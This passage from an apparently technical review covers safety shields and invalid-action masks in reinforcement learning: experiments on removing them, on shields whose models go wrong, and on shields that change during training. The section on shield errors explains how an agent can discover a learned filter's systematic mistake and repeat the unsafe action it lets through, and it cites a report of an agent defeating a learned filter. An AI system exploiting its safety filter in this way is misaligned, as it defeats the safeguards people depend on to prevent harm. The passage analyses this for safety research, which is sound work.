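*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, first released in June 2020, tested mask removal in a small strategy game. PPO agents had to harvest resources, and each action included selecting a square that contained one of their own units. The mask limited this choice, and the choice of attack target, to valid squares. After training, Huang and Ontañón evaluated the agents without the mask. The comparison agents trained without a mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. The table gives average returns over four seeds, using the best penalty for each map.

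| Map size | Trained and tested with mask | Mask removed for testing | Trained with penalty, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 0.5 |

The agents depended on the mask, increasingly so as the maps got larger. On the three larger maps, they still did far better without it than agents trained with penalties. On the largest map, the mask-trained agent selected an invalid square about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps once the mask was removed. If the games ran to the end, about a quarter of its choices were valid. Random choices would be valid about 0.35 percent of the time, because the map has 576 squares and usually only two are valid.

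If each invalid choice had caused a crash instead of wasting time, the agent would rarely have lasted more than a step or two.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a much more severe effect. One of their tests used Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and descends through a dungeon. Many actions work only in particular places; going downstairs, for instance, is valid only on a staircase.

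Researchers trained PPO agents with three types of network. With the largest network, agents trained with a mask earned a return of 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it, while agents trained without a mask earned 43.9. The pattern was the same for the other two networks. Even in a simple corridor task, agents trained with a mask earned nearly the maximum return of 1 with it, but only 0.1 to 0.3 without it.

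These figures may overstate the effect of simply removing a mask. Zabounidis and colleagues label the test condition "predicted masks", meaning that the network itself predicts which actions are valid, but the ordinary mask-trained agents had never learned to do this. If an untrained predictor supplied their masks, it could have blocked useful actions as well as allowed useless ones.

### Learning to predict the mask

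Training without a mask has its own drawback, which Zabounidis and colleagues explain through shared weights. Suppose the score of action a in state s is φ(s) · wₐ, where φ(s) is a list of features the network computes from the state and wₐ is that action's weights. If the agent tries the "go downstairs" action in a corridor and nothing happens, the update changes wₐ to lower the action's score there. This also lowers its score in other states with similar features, including at a staircase the agent has not yet reached.

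They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of the action at its first useful state is at most

e^(−K)/n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the total of the effects of the earlier updates. With 43 actions, the agent starts with a probability of 2.3 percent of trying to go downstairs. If K reaches 5.5, the probability is below 0.01 percent. The theorem requires the invalid action to be worse than some valid one in every visited state, and the visited states to have features similar enough to the useful one. It also treats the features as fixed, although a real network changes them during training.

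In Craftax, the unmasked agent's probability of going downstairs at a staircase fell below 0.01 percent within 50 million frames. It then stayed below 1 percent for more than 100 million frames, until the agent had visited enough staircases to relearn the action. The masked agent's probability stayed high throughout.

The mask prevents this suppression, but with it the network does not need to learn to distinguish a staircase from a corridor. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore add an output for each action that predicts whether the action is valid. The agent trains with the true mask and uses the predicted one afterwards. They give more weight to prediction errors that would change the policy, since misjudging an action the agent would never choose does no harm.

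With these predictions, the largest network earned a return of 43.2 in Craftax without the true mask, close to the 43.9 earned by agents trained without a mask but below the 48.8 it earned with the true mask. The weighting mattered, because a more standard way of training the predictor gave a return of only 21.2.

This method replaces the shield with a learned one instead of teaching the policy to act without one. The learned shield's predictions were about 99 percent accurate, which was enough for a game where most mistakes only waste a turn. A learned safety shield with the same error rate could still allow dangerous actions and would have no formal guarantee.

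### Removing the shield during training

The experiments described so far froze the policy before removing the shield. Carr and colleagues instead removed the shield partway through training and let the agent keep learning. They had in mind cases where the shield is overcautious or where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous.

The experiments used six grid tasks in which the agent cannot fully observe its situation. In one, a rover has to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In another, the agent has to find the exit of a maze with hidden traps. Rewards are rare, so an unshielded agent can go a long time without finding any. In a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, an agent choosing random actions reached the exit about 1 percent of the time without a shield and 8 percent with one.

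The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that learns from complete episodes. Carr and colleagues removed the shield from some agents suddenly after 1,000 episodes. For others, they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of safety violations across the six tasks, with at most one per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
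|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was suddenly removed had about half as many violations at the end as agents that had never had one. But they had come to rely on the shield, since they had no violations in the first 1,000 episodes and then had violations in almost half of the remaining 4,000. Phasing out the shield nearly eliminated this problem, and these agents earned about as much reward as agents that kept their shield.

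The shield was still active some of the time during learning, so the count of 27 violations partly reflects its protection. The count after learning is a better measure of what the agents had learned. In the comparison of rewards, the agents also kept a state estimator, which uses a partial model of the environment to list the states the agent could be in. A machine that loses its shield because it has no such model would lose the estimator too.

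A calculation suggests why removing the shield gradually can help. In the earlier masked softmax example, the agent would choose the blocked action about 12 percent of the time without its mask. If an episode passes through ten such states and the blocked action is always fatal, an agent whose shield is removed suddenly fails in about 71 percent of episodes. If the shield still works 90 percent of the time, independently at each step, the agent fails in about 11 percent. It then learns from occasional failures while still reaching the goal often enough to retain that behavior. Carr and colleagues tested both sudden and gradual removal, but did not test whether this mixture of successes and failures explains why gradual removal can help.

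### Why the experiments disagree

Separating the two comparisons resolves part of the disagreement. The table summarises the results after the shield is removed. The results shown for Hamilton and colleagues are for PPO in two-dimensional docking with the implicit simplex filter.

| Experiment | When the shield was removed | Compared with the shield on | Compared with training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
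| Hamilton and colleagues, no penalty | After training | Much worse | Slightly better |
| Hamilton and colleagues, with penalty | After training | Worse | Much worse |
| Könighofer and colleagues | After training | Worse | Worse |
| *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking*, larger maps | After training | Worse | Much better |
| Zabounidis and colleagues, mask only | After training | Much worse | Much worse |
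| Carr and colleagues, sudden | During training | Worse | Better |
| Carr and colleagues, phased out | During training | Slightly worse | Much better |

In every row, the agents did worse without their shield. The experiments differ mainly in whether those agents then did better or worse than agents that had never had one, which depends partly on how well agents could learn without a shield.

**Reward sparsity.** Shielded training gave the largest lasting advantage where unshielded agents rarely found a reward, as in the larger strategy maps and Carr and colleagues' grid tasks. In Snake, apples give frequent rewards, and the unshielded agent learned to win 87 percent of its games. When Carr and colleagues tested part of this explanation by letting the agent observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. In a second test, more frequent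 rewards sped up early learning but could lower final performance, and shielded agents still did better. Neither test involved removing the shield.

Removing the shield probably does more harm in some tasks than in others because mistakes have different consequences. An agent that wastes a turn in a strategy game can try again, but a collision in Snake usually loses the game. The same number of bad choices can therefore reduce performance slightly in one task and severely in another. None of these experiments tested this explanation by changing the consequences of a mistake while keeping everything else the same.

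There is direct evidence that feedback about unsafe actions helps agents once the shield is removed. Feedback about blocked actions raised unshielded wins in Snake from 698 to 776, and a penalty for interventions raised the rate of successful docking without the filter from 34 to 46 percent. In both cases, the agents still did much worse than agents that had trained without a shield and experienced violations. Zabounidis and colleagues got the best results from feedback by training agents to predict which actions were valid, but their agents still used those predictions to block actions during the test.

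**The timing and speed of removal.** Agents can correct their mistakes if they lose their shield during training, but not if their policy is already frozen. Carr and colleagues compared sudden and gradual removal, and their results are good evidence that speed matters in their tasks. But the agents kept learning in both cases, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a gradual change from the benefit of further learning. A more informative experiment would phase out the shield in Snake or docking, where agents that lost their shield after training did worst compared with agents trained without one.

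Phasing out a shield also brings back the failures it was meant to prevent. Even the gradual method led to an average of 27 violations per task, which would be a serious problem on a real vehicle. An engineer can avoid that problem by phasing out the shield in simulation, but the finished policy still has no guarantee of safety. Könighofer and colleagues therefore conclude that wherever safety must be guaranteed, the shield has to stay on after training, whether or not the agent trained with one.

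## What happens when the environment changes or the shield is wrong

A shield that stays on after training protects the agent only while the shield's model fits the environment. The model can stop fitting because the environment changes, or it can be wrong from the start because the shield learned it from too little data. If the environment changes in a way that leaves the shield correct, the agent stays safe but may do its task badly.

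### The environment changes and the shield stays correct

Suppose engineers built the braking car's shield for wet roads, where full braking slows the car by only 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the shield allows 40 metres for stopping, although 25 would be enough on a dry road. If the agent trains on dry roads and it starts to rain, every executed action is still safe.

Some of what the agent learned on a dry road no longer holds on a wet one. Half pressure on the brake slowed the car at 4 m/s² on the dry road, but slows it at only 2.5 m/s² on the wet road. The agent therefore brakes too gently, and the shield overrides it more often. The optimality theorem of Oh and colleagues also applies to the wet road, but only for an agent that trains there. If the agent's policy is frozen after training on the dry road, the shield still keeps the car safe, but the agent may perform worse.

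*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Bastani lengthened a pole-balancing task after designing a model predictive shield for it. The shield's guarantee still held, but the reward fell significantly.

In a competitive game, a new opponent also changes the environment. Wu and colleagues trained a filter for a four-legged robot against a simulated adversary that tried to make it fail, so that the filter would not depend on one style of play. The robot then played a touchdown game against a person, whose movements were not part of its training. As attacker, it reached the line in 7 of 10 trials and stayed safe in 8. As defender, it protected the line in 7 of 10 and stayed safe in 9. The best unfiltered policy reached the line in 5 trials and stayed safe in 6 as attacker, and protected the line in 6 and stayed safe in 8 as defender.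 With only ten trials per role, these differences are weak evidence, and they don't separate the filter's protection from what the policy learned by training with it.

### The shield's model becomes wrong

Suppose a car's shield is designed for dry-road braking of 8 m/s², but rain cuts this to 5 m/s². The shield lets the car approach a wall at 20 m/s until it is 25 metres away, then brakes fully. The car hits the wall at about 12 m/s. The safety proof is still valid for the model and still applies on dry stretches of road, but not on wet ones.

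Training with an intervention penalty does not help here. An agent trained to avoid overrides learned the shield's limit on a dry road, so it may brake at 25 metres and crash without triggering an override.

Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues tested such a change in a version of FrozenLake with 100 squares, 16 of them holes. The agent used Q-learning with a table of values. Its shield predicted the result of each move with a small neural network and chose the safe move with the highest estimated value. For the first 350 episodes, each move took the agent one square. Then the ice became slippery, so each move took it two squares in the same direction. Later the ice returned to normal. They ran 50 trials of 700 episodes each.

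The shielded agent reached no unsafe states in the first 350 episodes, but it reached some right after the ice became slippery. If a hole is two squares ahead, the shield's old model predicts that the agent will stop just short of it, so the shield allows the move and the agent slides in. The shield recovered only after it had collected new data, 1,000 samples at a time, and retrained its model.

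The Fear Field adds a margin around holes during this period. It measures how far the robot landed from its predicted position and forbids every square within that distance of a hole. After a slip of one extra square, the squares next to holes are forbidden, so the shield blocks the move in the example. The margin disappears once the model has correctly predicted 800 steps in a row.

| Method | Rate of unsafe states |
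|---|---|
| Q-learning without a shield | 0.772% |
| With the shield | 0.0156% |
| With the shield and the Fear Field | 0.0018% |

These rates understate the danger just after the change because they are averages over whole trials, including the long period when the shield's model was right. The Fear Field reacts only after a wrong prediction, so the first slip can still end in a hole. In 60 percent of the trials, the agent with the Fear Field reached no unsafe state.

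The margin can block the route the agent had learned, and the agent then needs more time to find another. In 2 of the 50 trials, the agent never recovered after the ice returned to normal. The shield's model had not updated properly, so the agent kept ending up in unsafe states, and these short episodes supplied no useful data for correcting the model. Errors in the model were also easy to detect in this test, because the grid is deterministic and any wrong prediction means that the model is wrong. Where outcomes are random, a single wrong prediction is much weaker evidence of an error in the model.

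*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that adapts without retraining. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that neural networks learned beforehand, and it uses recent steps to recalculate only the weights. The shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and lowers each action's safety score by a margin based on recent prediction errors. It then picks at random among the actions with the best scores, or takes the least unsafe one if none passes.

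The experiments used simulated robots, with gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia varying between episodes. These parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. Combined with a training objective that discourages risky actions, the shield gave a better balance of return and violations than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The shield increased running time by 5 to 45 percent.

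Kwon and colleagues' guarantee is much weaker than an ordinary shield's. Provided that a safe action is always available, the long-run share of steps with a violation is no higher than the rate at which the error margin fails. They set that rate at 2 percent, which would allow 20 violations in an episode of 1,000 steps. They also warn of false confidence if the data used to build the model cover extreme conditions poorly.

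### Why training can make shield errors matter more

The harm a shield's errors cause depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe actions. If a shield randomly misses 1 percent of unsafe proposals, an agent that makes more of them will, on average, carry out more unsafe actions.

| Steps with an unsafe proposal | Unsafe actions executed | Chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 steps | 99.3% |
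| 1% | 1 in 10,000 steps | 9.5% |

The shield is the same in both rows. An agent that trains behind a correct projecting shield without a penalty can easily end up in the first row, because unsafe proposals don't lower its reward. Its training runs look safe, and the problem appears only when the shield makes mistakes. Removing the shield is the extreme case, in which every unsafe proposal gets through.

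The calculation also assumes that the misses are random. A learned shield usually makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same state and proposal, so an agent can learn to repeat an unsafe proposal that the shield allowed. Suppose the shield in the speed example wrongly allows speeds from 1.495 to 1.505. If unsafe proposals are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it misses 1 percent of them. But a speed of 1.5 earns 0, while the best safe speed earns −0.25. Unless a crash lowers the agent's reward by more than 0.25, an agent that finds this error will propose 1.5 at every step. The miss rate then rises from 1 to 100 percent, although the shield hasn't changed. *Trial without Error* (Saunders et al., 2018) reports that an agent defeated a learned filter.

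Zhang and colleagues trained their filter with a penalty for actions it predicted to be unsafe. In their line task, the reward is highest beyond the safe limit. When they cut the maximum penalty weight to a quarter, only 0.01 percent of runs in that task stayed safe, and the average return rose to −208, above the −219 of the best safe policy. In the Circle task, the same cut left 95.3 percent of runs safe. The harm from a weakness in a filter therefore depends on how much the agent gains by getting past it.

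Training behind an imperfect filter can also make an agent safer, if the agent is penalized for the filter's errors. In Wu and colleagues' touchdown game, a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once, even if its filter allowed the action. In the simulated version with an attacker and a defender, policies trained with the filter stayed safe in 87.9 percent of games. Policies trained by other methods and given the same filter afterwards stayed safe in 69.1 to 76.6 percent. One of those methods ended training episodes at each violation, and its policies were no safer with the filter (69.1 percent) than without it (69.7 percent). Wu and colleagues observe that policies trained without the filter repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states.

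The advantage nearly disappeared when both robots were attacking. In those games, policies trained with the filter stayed safe 90.0 percent of the time, and the other policies 84.3 to 91.5 percent.

### Shields that are uncertain from the start

When a shield learns its model from data, its guarantee depends on how well the data cover the true dynamics. If the model is wrong, the agent learns under the wrong limits even if the environment never changes. It gets no experience of safe actions that the shield blocks by mistake, and it may come to rely on unsafe ones that the shield allows.

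A shield can rely on its best estimate of a risk or allow for error in that estimate. Suppose a robot moves along an icy edge ten times without slipping. The best estimate of the chance of slipping is zero, so a shield that relies on it treats the edge as safe. But a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the same data runs from 0 to 31 percent. After 1,000 moves without a slip, its upper end falls to about 0.4 percent.

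Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use intervals of this kind, but set them so that they have 95 percent confidence that every interval in the model contains the true probability, which makes each interval wider. With 100 unknown probabilities, dividing the allowed error equally would raise the upper end after ten moves from 31 to 56 percent. The researchers prove that if all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals, every policy the shield allows meets the safety requirement.

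In the experiments, shields built from best estimates often earned high rewards but, unlike the robust shields, frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so small differences in safety would be hard to see. A policy that fails in 5 percent of episodes gets through 15 without a failure almost half the time. The intervals describe the environment that supplied the samples, so they offer no protection if it later changes.

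*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a learned model for continuous systems that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The shield works like model predictive shielding, except that it represents the possible states at each simulated step as an ellipsoid, and the whole ellipsoid has to pass the safety check. The ellipsoid is larger where the model is less certain.

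The method does not require known dynamics, but engineers must still supply the backup controller and its safe region, bounds on outside disturbances, and the size of the sensor noise. The model's uncertainty estimates must also be reliable. If they are, adding up the risks of the individual steps gives an upper limit on the risk for the whole run. For instance, a risk of 0.0001 per step means a total risk of at most 10 percent over 1,000 steps.

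The table shows average returns over five runs in four of the ten tasks. Both shielded methods had a measured safety of 100 percent at the end of training. The model predictive shield used the exact dynamics, without noise, while CPO had neither a model nor a backup controller.

| Task | Shield with learned model | Shield with exact model | CPO | Safety of CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole with a target speed | 30.7 | 43.2 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
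| Car climbing a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | −1.8 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

The perfect safety holds only once the learned model is reliable. Goodall and Belardinelli report violations early in training, when the agent most needs a shield. The trained policy was also still unsafe without the shield. It practises unshielded inside the learned model, where an unsafe state only ends the run and stops further rewards. In the hopping task, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller, not the learned policy, earned the 1,000 points.

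A simpler approach is to make a learned filter more cautious by adjusting its threshold. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) reports that this worked on a real soft silicone limb despite a large gap between simulation and reality, but it offers no safety guarantee when such a gap exists.

Sometimes a disturbance leaves no safe action, and a shield can only limit the damage. Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot that was pushed near a protected area. With their learned filter, the robot stayed out of the area in 85.5 percent of runs, compared with 21.5 percent for an ordinary walking policy. It sometimes let itself fall away from the area instead of keeping its balance, which lowered its average return from 123 to 80. A simpler barrier filter kept it out almost as often (84.5 percent) with a return of 116, so most of the gain in safety did not require the learned filter.

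### When the shield changes during training

A shield that improves as data come in changes the filtered environment while the agent is learning. Suppose the shield in the speed example first limits the vehicle to 0.5 and later raises the limit to 1. A proposal of 0.9 earns −1 under the first limit and −0.36 under the second. If the replay buffer holds equal numbers of both results, the algorithm will estimate that the proposal earns −0.68, which is wrong under either limit.

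Whether the agent benefits from the looser limit then depends on what it learned earlier. An agent that settled on a speed of 0.5 to avoid intervention penalties keeps earning −1 until it tries something faster. If an agent always proposes 2, its speed rises to 1 immediately and it earns −0.25 without learning anything, but it depends completely on the new limit being right.

Storing executed actions would keep the old data valid, because a speed of 0.5 earns −1 whatever the shield does, but an algorithm that learns this way may ignore the shield. Zhang and colleagues instead hold the filter fixed during each policy update and train the policy with PPO, which uses only recent data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* retrains both the policy and the filter from scratch in each round to avoid poor local optima. As a result, each policy also trains with only one filter. Kwon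 and colleagues give the policy the shield's current estimate of the dynamics as an input, so the policy can respond differently as the estimate changes. None of these experiments isolates the harm that a changing shield does to learning.

The agent's behaviour also affects what the shield learns. Zhang and colleagues' filter normally learns partly from runs in which a backup policy takes over. Without those runs, the average share of safe runs in the line task fell from 100 to 83.9 percent, and results varied widely across the three training runs.

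A shield can also block the experience that would correct it. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without a model and build one from the agent's experience. Their algorithm treats situations as equivalent if they have led to the same results, so the shield can block an action the agent has never tried. The shield allows actions it has no evidence about, because otherwise the agent could hardly explore. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit, once the agent has explored every action the shield still permits, in episodes long enough to reach every state.

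Waga and colleagues compared shielded with unshielded training on seven tasks, with 30 runs each. In a car racing task, the shield reduced the number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour by about 77 percent and raised the average reward of the final policies from 376 to 622. In a grid shared with a second robot, it reduced such episodes by only 20 percent, from 6,996 to 5,623. The final policies were worse than unshielded ones, with an average reward of 0.07 instead of 0.37 and a safe rate of 73 instead of 80 percent. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably generalised too far and blocked useful exploration.

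*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* takes the more cautious approach of requiring the filter to keep the agent away from regions where predictions are unreliable, as well as from failures. It identifies these regions by training several models on the same data and checking where they disagree. As the agent collects data near the edge of the reliable region, that region grows and the filter restricts the agent less.

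The method needs some initial data and a definition of failure, but no model of the dynamics. On two simulated tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods. On a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to a goal, no run had more than one failure. On a walking robot with 17 state variables, its return matched that of an established safe learning method but then stopped improving. The paper suggests that the reliable region is hard to expand with so many variables. An unprotected agent that also used a learned model earned higher returns on both tasks.
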